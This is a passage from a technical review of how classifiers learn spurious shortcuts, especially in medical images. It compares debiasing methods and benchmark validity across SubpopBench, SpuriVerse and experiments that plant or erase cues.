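| GroupDRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 59.2% | 67.4% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| Resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 30.6% | 64.3% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 61.8% | 68.1% | 33.3% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 60.8% | 67.1% | 38.0% | 66.2% |

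DFR beat ordinary training by 6.3 points on average, but that advantage comes entirely from Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert and CXRMultisite. On the other eight datasets, it was 0.6 points worse on average. Its largest gain, 34 points on CheXpert's chest X-rays, probably comes mostly from balancing the classes, since SubpopBench lists no spurious correlation for that dataset.

Results on Waterbirds poorly predicted results on MIMIC-CXR, another set of chest X-rays. All 16 alternatives to ordinary training in the main results beat it on Waterbirds, but only one did on MIMIC-CXR, by 0.1 points. CXRMultisite is the only medical dataset that SubpopBench lists as having a spurious correlation, and its smallest group has 574 of the 338,134 training images. The best method on CXRMultisite reached only 61.8%.

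Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the last layer and of the representation separately to see where the gains come from. Balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with rare classes. It made no difference on datasets where some cue values were merely rare. Neither kind of balancing helped when the test data contained cue values that were absent from training, as happens when a model is used at a hospital whose scanner type is missing from the training data.

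They also studied how to choose a model without group labels. On six datasets, they compared several rules for when to stop training with an ideal rule that uses worst-group test accuracy. Stopping when overall accuracy peaked gave worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal rule on average, and 30.9 points below it on CheXpert. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class peaked gave an average gap of 1.8 points.

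Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy can fail even when the classes are balanced. In the two-cue case, this rule would choose the predictor that follows the spurious cue, because that predictor is more accurate in each class. JTT also scored nine points below ordinary training on CelebA under this rule. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists JTT's score there as 81.1% with group labels for validation and 40.6% without them.

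Worst-group accuracy also does not account for false alarms. In SubpopBench, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. A model may find more of the sick patients in a neglected group only because it labels more patients as sick.

### Which benchmarks are valid

Bell and colleagues used SubpopBench's published worst-group scores to check whether the datasets favor the same methods. Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA and negatively with scores on NICO++. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, where models must recognize 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water or dim light.

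This reversal disappears in the comparison without group labels, where DFR led on both datasets. NICO++ scores are also noisy. The reported score is the lowest accuracy among 360 groups, each a combination of object and context. The 17,483 test images average about 49 per group, so one image changes a group's accuracy by about two points. DFR's three-point lead over ordinary training was smaller than either method's standard deviation across random seeds.

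Bell and colleagues then trained models, with group labels available throughout, to test which benchmarks are suitable for comparing removal methods. A valid benchmark should make ordinary training fail for some groups, which they measured by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. It should also separate the methods, which they measured by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. ImageNetBG, in which nine classes of object appear on varied backgrounds, failed both tests. Its standard deviation across groups was 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds, and its standard deviation across methods was 2.16 points, compared with 5.31. The cutoff is loose, since MetaShift passed with a standard deviation across methods of only 2.95 points.

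Their remaining test, convergent validity, requires a benchmark to agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones. To measure similarity, they introduced a statistic for how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X_{\text{WG}}$ and $Y_{\text{WG}}$ are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is an ordinary model, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with reweighting. If the ordinary model assigns a probability of 0.20 to the correct label of a single image and the reweighted model assigns 0.75, $K$ for that image would be $\ln(0.75/0.20)$, or 1.32.

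That is the value for Waterbirds. CelebA has a $K$ of 2.39, CheXpert 1.35, MetaShift 0.18 and NICO++ −0.47. A negative value means that reweighting made the correct labels in the worst group less probable. Spurious correlation is therefore probably not what makes NICO++ difficult, which may explain why a method that does well on Waterbirds will not necessarily do well on NICO++.

As intended, $K$ rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same $K$ as the original. Waterbirds, Citybirds and CelebA did best on convergent validity, while MultiNLI failed. That failure is hard to interpret because $K$ depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing values from image and language networks.

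$K$ measures the benefit of one removal method, reweighting, so benchmarks with similar values of $K$ should agree to some extent on methods that resemble reweighting. This limits what we can conclude from their agreement. Computing $K$ also requires group labels, which many developers do not have.

The best methods in the new runs differed from those in the published scores. LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, scored highest on Waterbirds, with 87.0%. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model classifies with low confidence, scored highest on NICO++, with 37.8%.

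### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend that a developer compute $K$ for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best on it. They compared this rule with two simpler ones. One picks the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which is GroupDRO. The other averages over only the valid benchmarks and picks resampling. The table's last column gives the recommended rule's margin over the better of these two, in percentage points of worst-group accuracy.

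| Dataset | GroupDRO | Resampling | Closest benchmark and its best method | Accuracy of that method | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | CheXpert: class-balanced loss | 87.41% | +0.19 |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | Citybirds: reweighting | 73.95% | −0.26 |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | Waterbirds: LISA | 88.52% | −0.94 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | Waterbirds: LISA | 71.09% | +0.10 |
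| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | Colored MNIST: LISA | 72.31% | −7.69 |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | MetaShift: resampling | 35.56% | 0.00 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | Citybirds: reweighting | 86.68% | +1.11 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | NICO++: focal loss | 59.25% | +0.44 |

The rule gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, but one of those, NICO++, was a tie, and the margins on the other four were between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The largest margin was on Waterbirds, whose closest benchmark is a copy of Waterbirds itself. On MetaShift the rule lost 7.7 points because the closest valid benchmark, Colored MNIST, was not very close, with a $K$ of 0.80 compared with 0.18 for MetaShift.

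The closest-benchmark rule averages 71.8% over the eight datasets, compared with 72.3% for using resampling everywhere and 71.5% for using GroupDRO everywhere. These results give a developer little reason to prefer the rule to plain resampling. The rule also uses little information about a dataset. It matched the chest X-rays in CheXpert with pictures of birds on streets and farmland because the two datasets have almost the same $K$.

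### How many examples contain the cue

The popular benchmarks may also favor methods that work without group labels. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, separate two properties of a biased dataset. The magnitude of bias for a cue value $a$ is the divergence between the overall distribution of the label $y$ and its distribution among examples with that cue value. The prevalence of bias is the share of examples whose cue value has a magnitude above some threshold $\theta$:

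$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\, P(y \mid s=a)\big), \qquad \text{prevalence} = \sum_{a:\,\rho_a>\theta} P(s=a)$$

Here $s$ is the cue, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. In the Waterbirds training data, the magnitude is about 0.96 for water backgrounds and 0.43 for land, both above the threshold of 0.1 that Kuang and colleagues use. Every image has one background or the other, so the prevalence is 1.

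They found much lower prevalence in data that nobody had constructed to be biased. It was 0.08 for the correlation between men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of internet images. It was 0.15 for the correlation between race and risk level in COMPAS, a dataset of scores from a commercial program that assesses whether convicted people will reoffend.

Kuang and colleagues also prove that when the cue and label each have two values, high prevalence requires both values of the cue to be strongly informative. This is possible only when the cue is about as common as the label and both are close to an even split. Suppose 5% of photographed moles are malignant and rulers appear mostly in those photographs. A ruler is then strong evidence of malignancy, but its absence only raises the chance that a mole is benign from 95% to nearly 100%.

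Methods such as JTT work less well when few images contain the shortcut. They train a first model to rely on the shortcut, then treat its errors as counterexamples. Suppose the shortcut is misleading in 5% of the images that contain it, and the first model gets all of those wrong. It also gets 5% of the other images wrong because they are difficult. If all 1,000 images in a dataset contain the shortcut, the model makes 50 errors, all on counterexamples. If only 80 contain it, the model still makes 50 errors, but only four are on counterexamples, so the second model would train mostly on difficult images that have nothing to do with the shortcut.

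Kuang and colleagues report that existing methods without group labels failed on datasets with low prevalence, and they attribute the methods' success on benchmarks to high prevalence. COCO and COMPAS alone cannot establish what prevalence is typical in medicine, where it will depend on the cue. For example, a ruler appears in only some photographs, but every X-ray comes from some hospital, so the prevalence for a hospital cue could be high if hospitals differ enough in their share of sick patients.

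### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

A benchmark with one labelled cue cannot detect when a method makes a model rely more on a second cue. Li and colleagues, who built UrbanCars, documented this effect in 2023 and called it Whac-A-Mole. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that theory still does not explain when the effect occurs, and that any set of edits made to suppress shortcuts will cover only some of the shortcuts in real data.

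Adding a third cue to the two-cue case shows one way this can happen. Suppose a second spurious cue is also right 95% of the time in training, and all three cues are independent given the label. The most accurate predictor weights the spurious cues equally. It follows them when they agree, and when they disagree, they cancel out and it follows the real cue. If a developer removes the first spurious cue, the original two-cue case remains, and the best predictor always follows the second spurious cue.

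Suppose the benchmark has group labels only for the first cue. Where that cue misleads, the second cue is right in 95% of cases, and the real cue settles 85% of those correctly, so accuracy before removal is 80.75%. After removal, accuracy in this group is 95%, and the benchmark shows a gain of about 14 points. But where the second cue misleads, accuracy falls from 80.75% to zero.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual evaluation does not check whether the model uses features that matter for the task. This is true even when a benchmark labels both cues.

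### SpuriVerse and vision-language models

The benchmarks so far are for models trained on one task with known labels. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are trained on data too varied for anyone to annotate every cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for spurious cues in a model's errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks wrong. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious cue, and human annotators accepted 194 of those attributions.

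SpuriVerse is a set of 124 spurious correlations. To build it, researchers generated ten images with the spurious cue and ten without it for each accepted question. They kept the question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models. In one typical error, a model answers that a person near a lake is wet.

The best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the 124 original questions correctly, less than the 40.7% expected from guessing. The models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Part of the gap is due to selection, because GPT-4o had got every original question wrong. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the generated images with the same cues, although those images are also simpler.

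A prompt that warned of spurious cues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) raised accuracy more. Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on generated images for some of the cues, then tested the models on questions with other cues. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% for a Qwen model and from 41.6% to 80.0% for a Llama model. On ordinary questions, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 67.2% for the Qwen model and from 73.4% to 56.8% for the Llama model. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data reduced both the gains and the losses.

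They interpret the gain as a general ability to ignore distracting cues and attend to the whole scene. But the models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which works well on questions selected because that answer is wrong. The drop on ordinary questions also fits this explanation. The test is also small. Only about 25 original questions were held out, so each is worth about four percentage points.

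### Newer models and the same datasets

None of these comparisons includes a model from 2026, and only SpuriVerse includes models from 2025. Its newest models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all date from the first half of 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. DomainBed relies mainly on ResNet-50, an image network from 2015. Bell and colleagues reran SubpopBench's methods in 2024 with ResNet-50 and BERT, a language model from 2018. They tested the earlier results, but not whether those results hold for newer networks. The results may not hold, because SubpopBench's creators found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

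Researchers still test new methods on largely the same benchmarks. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues used Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift to validate a method that generates extra training images. In October, Jo and colleagues used Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments to validate a method that reweights training examples.

Baselines are also hard to compare. Luo and colleagues report 79.1% worst-group accuracy on MetaShift, which they present as the best result there, while SubpopBench lists ordinary training at 82.1%. The two figures may come from different tests, because researchers build different tasks from the MetaShift collection. Readers therefore cannot tell from the dataset's name whether the new method beats a well-tuned ordinary model.

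Adding label errors to a standard dataset can also change how the methods rank. Jo and colleagues compared their method on Waterbirds with an earlier one designed for wrong labels and with GroupDRO, and the three scored 90.9%, 91.0% and 90.6%, respectively. When they flipped 30% of the training labels at random, the scores fell to 85.3%, 68.9% and 52.2%. Jo and colleagues were testing their own method, however, and all the methods had a validation set with correct labels, which a hospital may lack.

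A win on Waterbirds or CelebA is good evidence that a method can reduce a network's reliance on one strong, known cue when the labels are mostly correct and the validation data include enough counterexamples, but weak evidence that it will beat resampling, or even a well-tuned ordinary model, on a hospital's X-rays. In SubpopBench, for example, DFR scored 20 points higher than ordinary training on Waterbirds but 1.5 points lower on MIMIC-CXR.

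## Experiments that plant or erase artifacts

Researchers can recreate the controlled conditions of Waterbirds in medical images by planting a cue, either a property the images already have, such as the patient's sex, or one they add, such as a watermark. They select training images so that the cue matches the label in a chosen fraction of cases, train a model, and test it on images where the link is missing or reversed. If the test sets are otherwise alike, any difference in accuracy between them comes from the model's reliance on the cue.

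In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) planted a spurious link in breast MRI data from more than 900 patients. The task was to tell slices that show a tumor from slices that do not. In one training set, every slice with a tumor came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner, a difference in field strength that people cannot see in the images. A standard image network trained on this set scored 99% on validation patients chosen in the same way, but 52% on randomly chosen patients. The same network scored 77% on random patients when it was trained without the planted link on as many patients, though about twice as many images.

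Accuracy fell less with other cues, even though they were also perfectly correlated with the label in training. When ethnicity was the cue, accuracy was 85% in validation and 72% on random patients, and the results for menopausal status were almost the same. How much a network relies on a cue therefore depends on how easily it can detect the cue as well as on the correlation.

Won and colleagues did not test any removal methods, and most such methods would not suit their training sets. The artifact is perfectly linked to the label in these sets, so two of the four groups are empty, but reweighting, GroupDRO and DFR need examples from every group. For this reason, counterexamples usually make up 2% to 10% of the training data in experiments that compare methods.

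### Gains grow with the strength of the link

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ten training procedures on three image collections. In each collection, a spurious cue coincided with the correct label in 95% of the training images. In the first, the model had to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, and the cue was line thickness. In the second, it had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from CheXpert, and the cue was the patient's sex. In the third, it had to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in retinal scans, and the cue was an artificial filter that weakened a narrow band of detail in the scan.

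Most of the procedures split the representation into two parts, $z_1$ for the label and $z_2$ for the cue, and penalize statistical dependence between them:

$$\min \; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_{\text{label}}(z_1) + L_{\text{cue}}(z_2)\big) + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

The procedures differ in the measure $D$. Distance correlation and mutual information are both zero exactly when the two parts are independent. A method called MINE estimates mutual information with an extra network. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero when the two parts have the same distribution, which would also be true if one were a copy of the other. MMD therefore does not measure dependence between the parts, which may explain its poor results more simply than Müller and Berens's suggestion that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

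The table gives results on test images where the link was reversed, so that it held in only 5% of cases. The performance measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the part of the X-ray representation meant for the label.

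| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex recovered (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| Resampling | 97% | 84% | 90% | 67% |
| Adversarial removal | 96% | 64% | 93% | 69% |
| Adversarial removal with resampling | 96% | 72% | 92% | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% | 76% |
| Distance correlation with resampling | 98% | 85% | 98% | 54% |
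| MINE | 98% | 85% | 97% | 52% |
| MMD | 91% | 49% | 82% | 82% |

On the X-rays, resampling alone did about as well as the best specialised methods, whose one-point lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. MINE also took 52 minutes to converge there, compared with two minutes for resampling. The specialised methods had a clearer lead on the retinal scans, where the cue was artificial. Adversarial removal scored 20 points lower than resampling on the X-rays. This may be because removing a strongly correlated cue conflicts with keeping task information, but adversarial removal did about as well as resampling on the other two collections.

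A model can also keep a cue without using it much, so measuring how much of the cue remains in the representation does not show whether the model relies on it. After resampling, line thickness could be recovered from the label part of the digit representation with 84% accuracy, slightly more than the 80% after ordinary training. Yet AUROC on the reversed test rose from 88% to 97%. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that changing the last layer can be enough to reduce a model's reliance on a cue.

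Müller and Berens then varied the strength of the link while keeping the reversed test. On the digits, no method improved substantially on ordinary training until the link held in more than 85% of training images. Most gained 5 to 10 points at 95%, and the best gained 25 to 30 at 98%. On the retinal scans, improvements appeared at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods helped when the link held in only 70% to 85% of images.

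The benefit may therefore be small for a developer whose data contain a moderate correlation, even if the correlation later reverses. But stronger correlations do occur. Müller and Berens defend their choice of 95% by citing a COVID-19 dataset in which DeGrave and colleagues found that almost all positive X-rays came from one source.

The 46% for ordinary training on X-rays also needs careful interpretation, because that model learned from a subset of CheXpert chosen to make the link between sex and disease misleading. A developer with the full collection would be unlikely to discard most of the counterexamples. The experiment shows that resampling can repair the damage from a strong link between sex and disease, but not that it would improve a model trained on the unaltered CheXpert collection.

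Real collections can contain several such links. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, planted two at once. Their model had to tell from a slice of a brain MRI scan whether a person was under 51 or over 57, while the person's sex and the study that supplied the scan each matched the age group in 90% of training images. When both links were reversed in testing, a model trained in the ordinary way was right 27.2% of the time. An earlier method that removes one cue was right 45.7% of the time, averaged over two models that each removed a different cue, which is still worse than guessing. This result is expected from the calculation with two spurious cues, because a model that loses one cue can follow the other.

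Fay and colleagues' own method, which separates the label from both cues, reached 82.8%, and resampling reached 81.9%. On a test set where neither cue was linked to the label, resampling did better, 87.3% against 82.6%. On reversed X-ray tests, the two methods were within a point of each other. Fay and colleagues object that resampling more than tripled the size of the training set and so took more computing time. A more serious problem is that the number of groups doubles with every yes-or-no cue. Ten cues and a yes-or-no label make 2,048 groups, many of which would be empty in a hospital's data.

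### Scarce data and a biased validation set

The smallest training set in those two-cue experiments had 2,896 images. Delzer and Bender allowed only 800 images for training and 200 for validation in most of their tests, and they left the planted link between cue and label in both. They used five datasets. In Squares, which is artificial, the label is the brightness of a small red square and the cue is the brightness of the background. Two datasets consist of CelebA photographs. In one, the label is whether the person is smiling and the cue is the opacity of an added watermark. In the other, the label is whether the person is blond and the cue is gender. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, and the cue is the difference in color between two hospitals' images. Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth,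 and the cue is their size.

The first four datasets come in two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the label in 98% of images, which leaves two rare groups. In the asymmetric version, the cue is evenly split in one class and split 98 to 2 in the other, which leaves one rare group. Every rare group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles keeps its natural distribution, with 117 of its 1,507 images in the smallest group.

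For each version, Delzer and Bender trained one network in the ordinary way from random parameters, then applied five removal methods to it. Two were GroupDRO and DFR, and the other three draw on techniques for explaining what a network responds to.

P-ClArC is a form of the projection described earlier. It computes the cue's direction $v$ within one class, because across classes the direction would also contain task information. For every image, it then replaces the component along $v$ with the average among images without the cue:

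$$a' = a - v v^{\top}(a - z)$$

where $a$ is the image's representation, $z$ is the average representation of images without the cue, and $v$ has length one. RR-ClArC uses the same direction but leaves the representation in place. It adds the penalty $\lambda\,(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v)^2$ to the loss, which is large when a small step along $v$ would change the model's output $f$.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new training images by using an image generator to change each photograph just enough to reverse the model's answer. A teacher then judges the result. For example, if the model switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the generator darkened a watermark, the teacher sees that the mouth is unchanged and keeps the label "not smiling". The image then joins the training data as a new example of a rare group, unsmiling faces with dark watermarks. CFKD discards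 images in which the smile itself changed. It needs no group labels and can work even when the original training data has no examples of a rare group.

The table shows each method's average group accuracy, which is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, and its worst-group accuracy. The four methods that need group labels used the true ones. In a symmetric version, a model that follows only the cue would have an average group accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

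| Dataset and version | Ordinary | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
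| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
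| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine versions. Its mean was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC, 75.2% for P-ClArC, 71.3% for GroupDRO, 68.8% for DFR and 64.7% for ordinary training.

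Bender helped develop CFKD and the image generator it uses, and Follicles first appeared in the paper that introduced CFKD. The setup also favored CFKD because its teacher, normally a human expert, was a second network trained on data with equally large groups. That balanced data was not used for the other methods. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 altered images, four for each original, which is far more work than labelling the cue in 1,000 photographs.

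The baselines ran under conditions that suit them badly. Delzer and Bender had no held-out data for DFR, so they used 32 of the original training images, or 372 for Follicles. The networks had usually fitted those 32 images perfectly, which left the new last layer little to learn. GroupDRO, which normally trains a network from the start, had the same problem. The comparison also leaves out plain resampling, which came close to the best method in the larger experiments.

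The ranking is different on the medical images. Over the two Camelyon17 versions and Follicles, mean worst-group accuracy was 65.4% for GroupDRO, 64.9% for P-ClArC, 63.4% for RR-ClArC, 51.4% for DFR and 49.6% for CFKD. In asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the altered tissue images but could not find out why, because judging them takes expertise in pathology. CFKD still had the highest average group accuracy on these three versions, though all five methods were within four points of one another. Three versions with one network each are too few to name a best method for medicine, but they show that a large lead on watermarks and colored squares does not always carry over to tissue.

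### When nobody has labelled the groups

Four of the five methods need group labels, which hospitals often lack. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). Like the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, SpRAy groups images using heatmaps that show what influenced the model's answer.

Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the cluster boundaries by hand on plots of the heatmaps. Although they knew which cue to look for, they found no usable labels for four of the nine versions, including both versions of Blond. In symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a rare group that had ten members, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

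The table covers the five versions where the labelling succeeded. It gives the mean of average group accuracy with each kind of label, and worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17.

| Method | Five versions, true labels | Five versions, SpRAy labels | Camelyon17 worst group, true labels | Camelyon17 worst group, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 63.7% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
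| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| GroupDRO | 71.0% | 70.2% | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% | 65.3% | 32.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 34.7% |

The means fell by less than four points, but on the tissue images three of the four methods did worse than ordinary training in the worst group. About a third of SpRAy's healthy-tissue labels for these images were wrong. The means also exclude the versions for which SpRAy found nothing, where a developer without labels could not have used these methods.

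Choosing settings was just as hard, because with only two validation images in a rare group, a single image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A model that still follows the shortcut and classifies only 20% of a rare group correctly would have a 4% chance of getting both images right, so a developer who tries 100 such models can expect about four perfect scores on that group. A model with 80% accuracy in the group would have a 36% chance of getting at least one image wrong.

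In Delzer and Bender's experiments, validation data sometimes favored the wrong settings. On asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy favored applying P-ClArC near the start of the network, but test accuracy was highest when it was applied in the middle. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6%, while an otherwise identical one that estimated the cue's direction differently would have scored 81.1%. RR-ClArC was especially prone to this problem because it has many settings, including a penalty strength that Delzer and Bender varied from 0.1 to ten million. On Follicles with SpRAy labels, its validation scores were unrelated to its test scores, and the chosen model did worse than one trained in the ordinary way. GroupDRO gave steadier results, probably because it has few settings. A developer with only a handful of counterexamples may therefore do better with a simple method and a short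 list of settings than with a more powerful method and a long search.

### Erasing artifacts and the traces that erasure leaves

Erasing the artifact from the images seems to avoid much of this trouble because the network then has nothing to unlearn, but it works only if the erased region contained the whole cue. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues tested this by blacking out the skin lesion in each photograph and training networks on what was left. The networks still distinguished malignant from benign lesions well above chance, so the surroundings must have contained cues to the diagnosis.

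In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models? Not So Fast* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila examined seven kinds of artifact, including rulers, ink marks, dark corners, hair and the borders of the gel that doctors apply before taking the picture. They built datasets in which the artifacts were correlated with one diagnosis in the training set and the opposite one in the test set, and used adversarial training to try to remove information about the artifacts from the model's representation. They concluded that the debiasing methods of the time were not ready to solve the problem for skin-lesion models.

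Studies of COVID-19 X-rays reached similar results. Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the center of each image, hiding most of the lungs, and their classifiers did about as well as on complete images (*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*). Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues instead kept only the lungs and found that a strong bias from the images' sources remained (*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19 in Chest X-Ray Images*, 2021). Keeping only the lungs removes text markers and image borders, but a scanner's contrast, noise and resolution also affect the pixels inside the lungs.

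Erasure can also create a new cue. Suppose 40% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones were photographed with a ruler, and a developer paints a grey patch over every ruler. The patch is now exactly as informative as the ruler was, and it may be easier for a network to detect because all the patches look alike. The developer can break the link by adding patches to a third of the benign images without rulers, which brings the share to 40% in both classes. The added patches must match the others in shape and position, or the network can tell them apart.

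*SilverLining* builds on this idea. The method trains a network to find the image regions that contain shortcuts, masks them, and applies the same pattern of changes in all classes. To handle cues spread over the whole image, such as brightness or scanner noise, it replaces 5% of the image's frequency content (the coarse and fine patterns that make it up) with content from an image known to be free of the shortcut.

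*Supplementary Material for SilverLining* (2026) reports a test on animal pictures, with shortcuts planted in 95% of the training images and none of the test images. For shortcuts confined to one region, the AUROC was 0.77 with ordinary training, 0.79 with simple masking and 0.87 with SilverLining. Simple masking improved the AUROC by only a fifth as much as SilverLining did. This fits the idea that networks learn from the mask, but simple masking could also have missed some of the artifacts or covered parts of the animals.

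Performance also depended on how much the method masked. In pneumonia X-rays with a planted regional shortcut, AUROC was 0.93 when it masked about 0.8% of the image patches. AUROC was 0.91 at 3.1%, probably because the masks covered signs of disease, and 0.88 at 0.2%, which left too much of the shortcut in place. The supplement recommends a test with reversed shortcuts to check whether a model has merely learned the altered shortcut. Developers can build such a test only for shortcuts they already know about.

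The frequency correction might itself leave an artifact. The *Supplementary Material for SilverLining* says in one place that the borrowed 5% comes from an image of the same class and in another that it comes from a different class. With only two classes, either rule ties the borrowed content to the label. Drawing at random from both classes would avoid this. SilverLining nonetheless raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.77 on chest X-rays from other institutions. This is better evidence than a planted test, though the gain is much smaller than the one on animals.

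### Cues that nobody planted

Every method in these experiments had the advantage that somebody already knew what to remove. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for cues the developer names in advance. In practice, developers often haven't looked for such cues. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* and concluded that most machine-learning studies of medical images neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

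Planted cues also tend to be easy to separate from the task. A watermark covers one corner of a photograph, and a filter changes every scan in the same way. Gender is harder to isolate because it shows in many features of a face. The four methods that use group labels raised average group accuracy by at most 2.4 points on Blond, compared with up to 28.5 on Squares. They gained less on Blond partly because the ordinary models relied less on gender to begin with, but those models' worst-group accuracy was only about 40%, so there was still room to improve. CFKD gained 6.4 and 11.0 points on the two versions of Blond.

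The valid sign of follicle growth is the number of cell layers, and follicles with more layers are usually larger. A method that removed all information about size could therefore also remove some of the evidence for growth. A watermark experiment cannot reveal this problem, because a watermark's opacity is unrelated to whether a person is smiling.

Even a dataset with a carefully planted artifact can contain cues that its makers did not intend. When Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to symmetric Camelyon17, it grouped the images by a black bar that partly covered a few of them, rather than by the hospitals' colors. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In Blond, SpRAy often grouped the photographs by background color instead of gender. Nobody had labelled the bars or the backgrounds, so Delzer and Bender could not measure whether the corrected models relied on them.

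## Measurements of hospital signatures in pathology models

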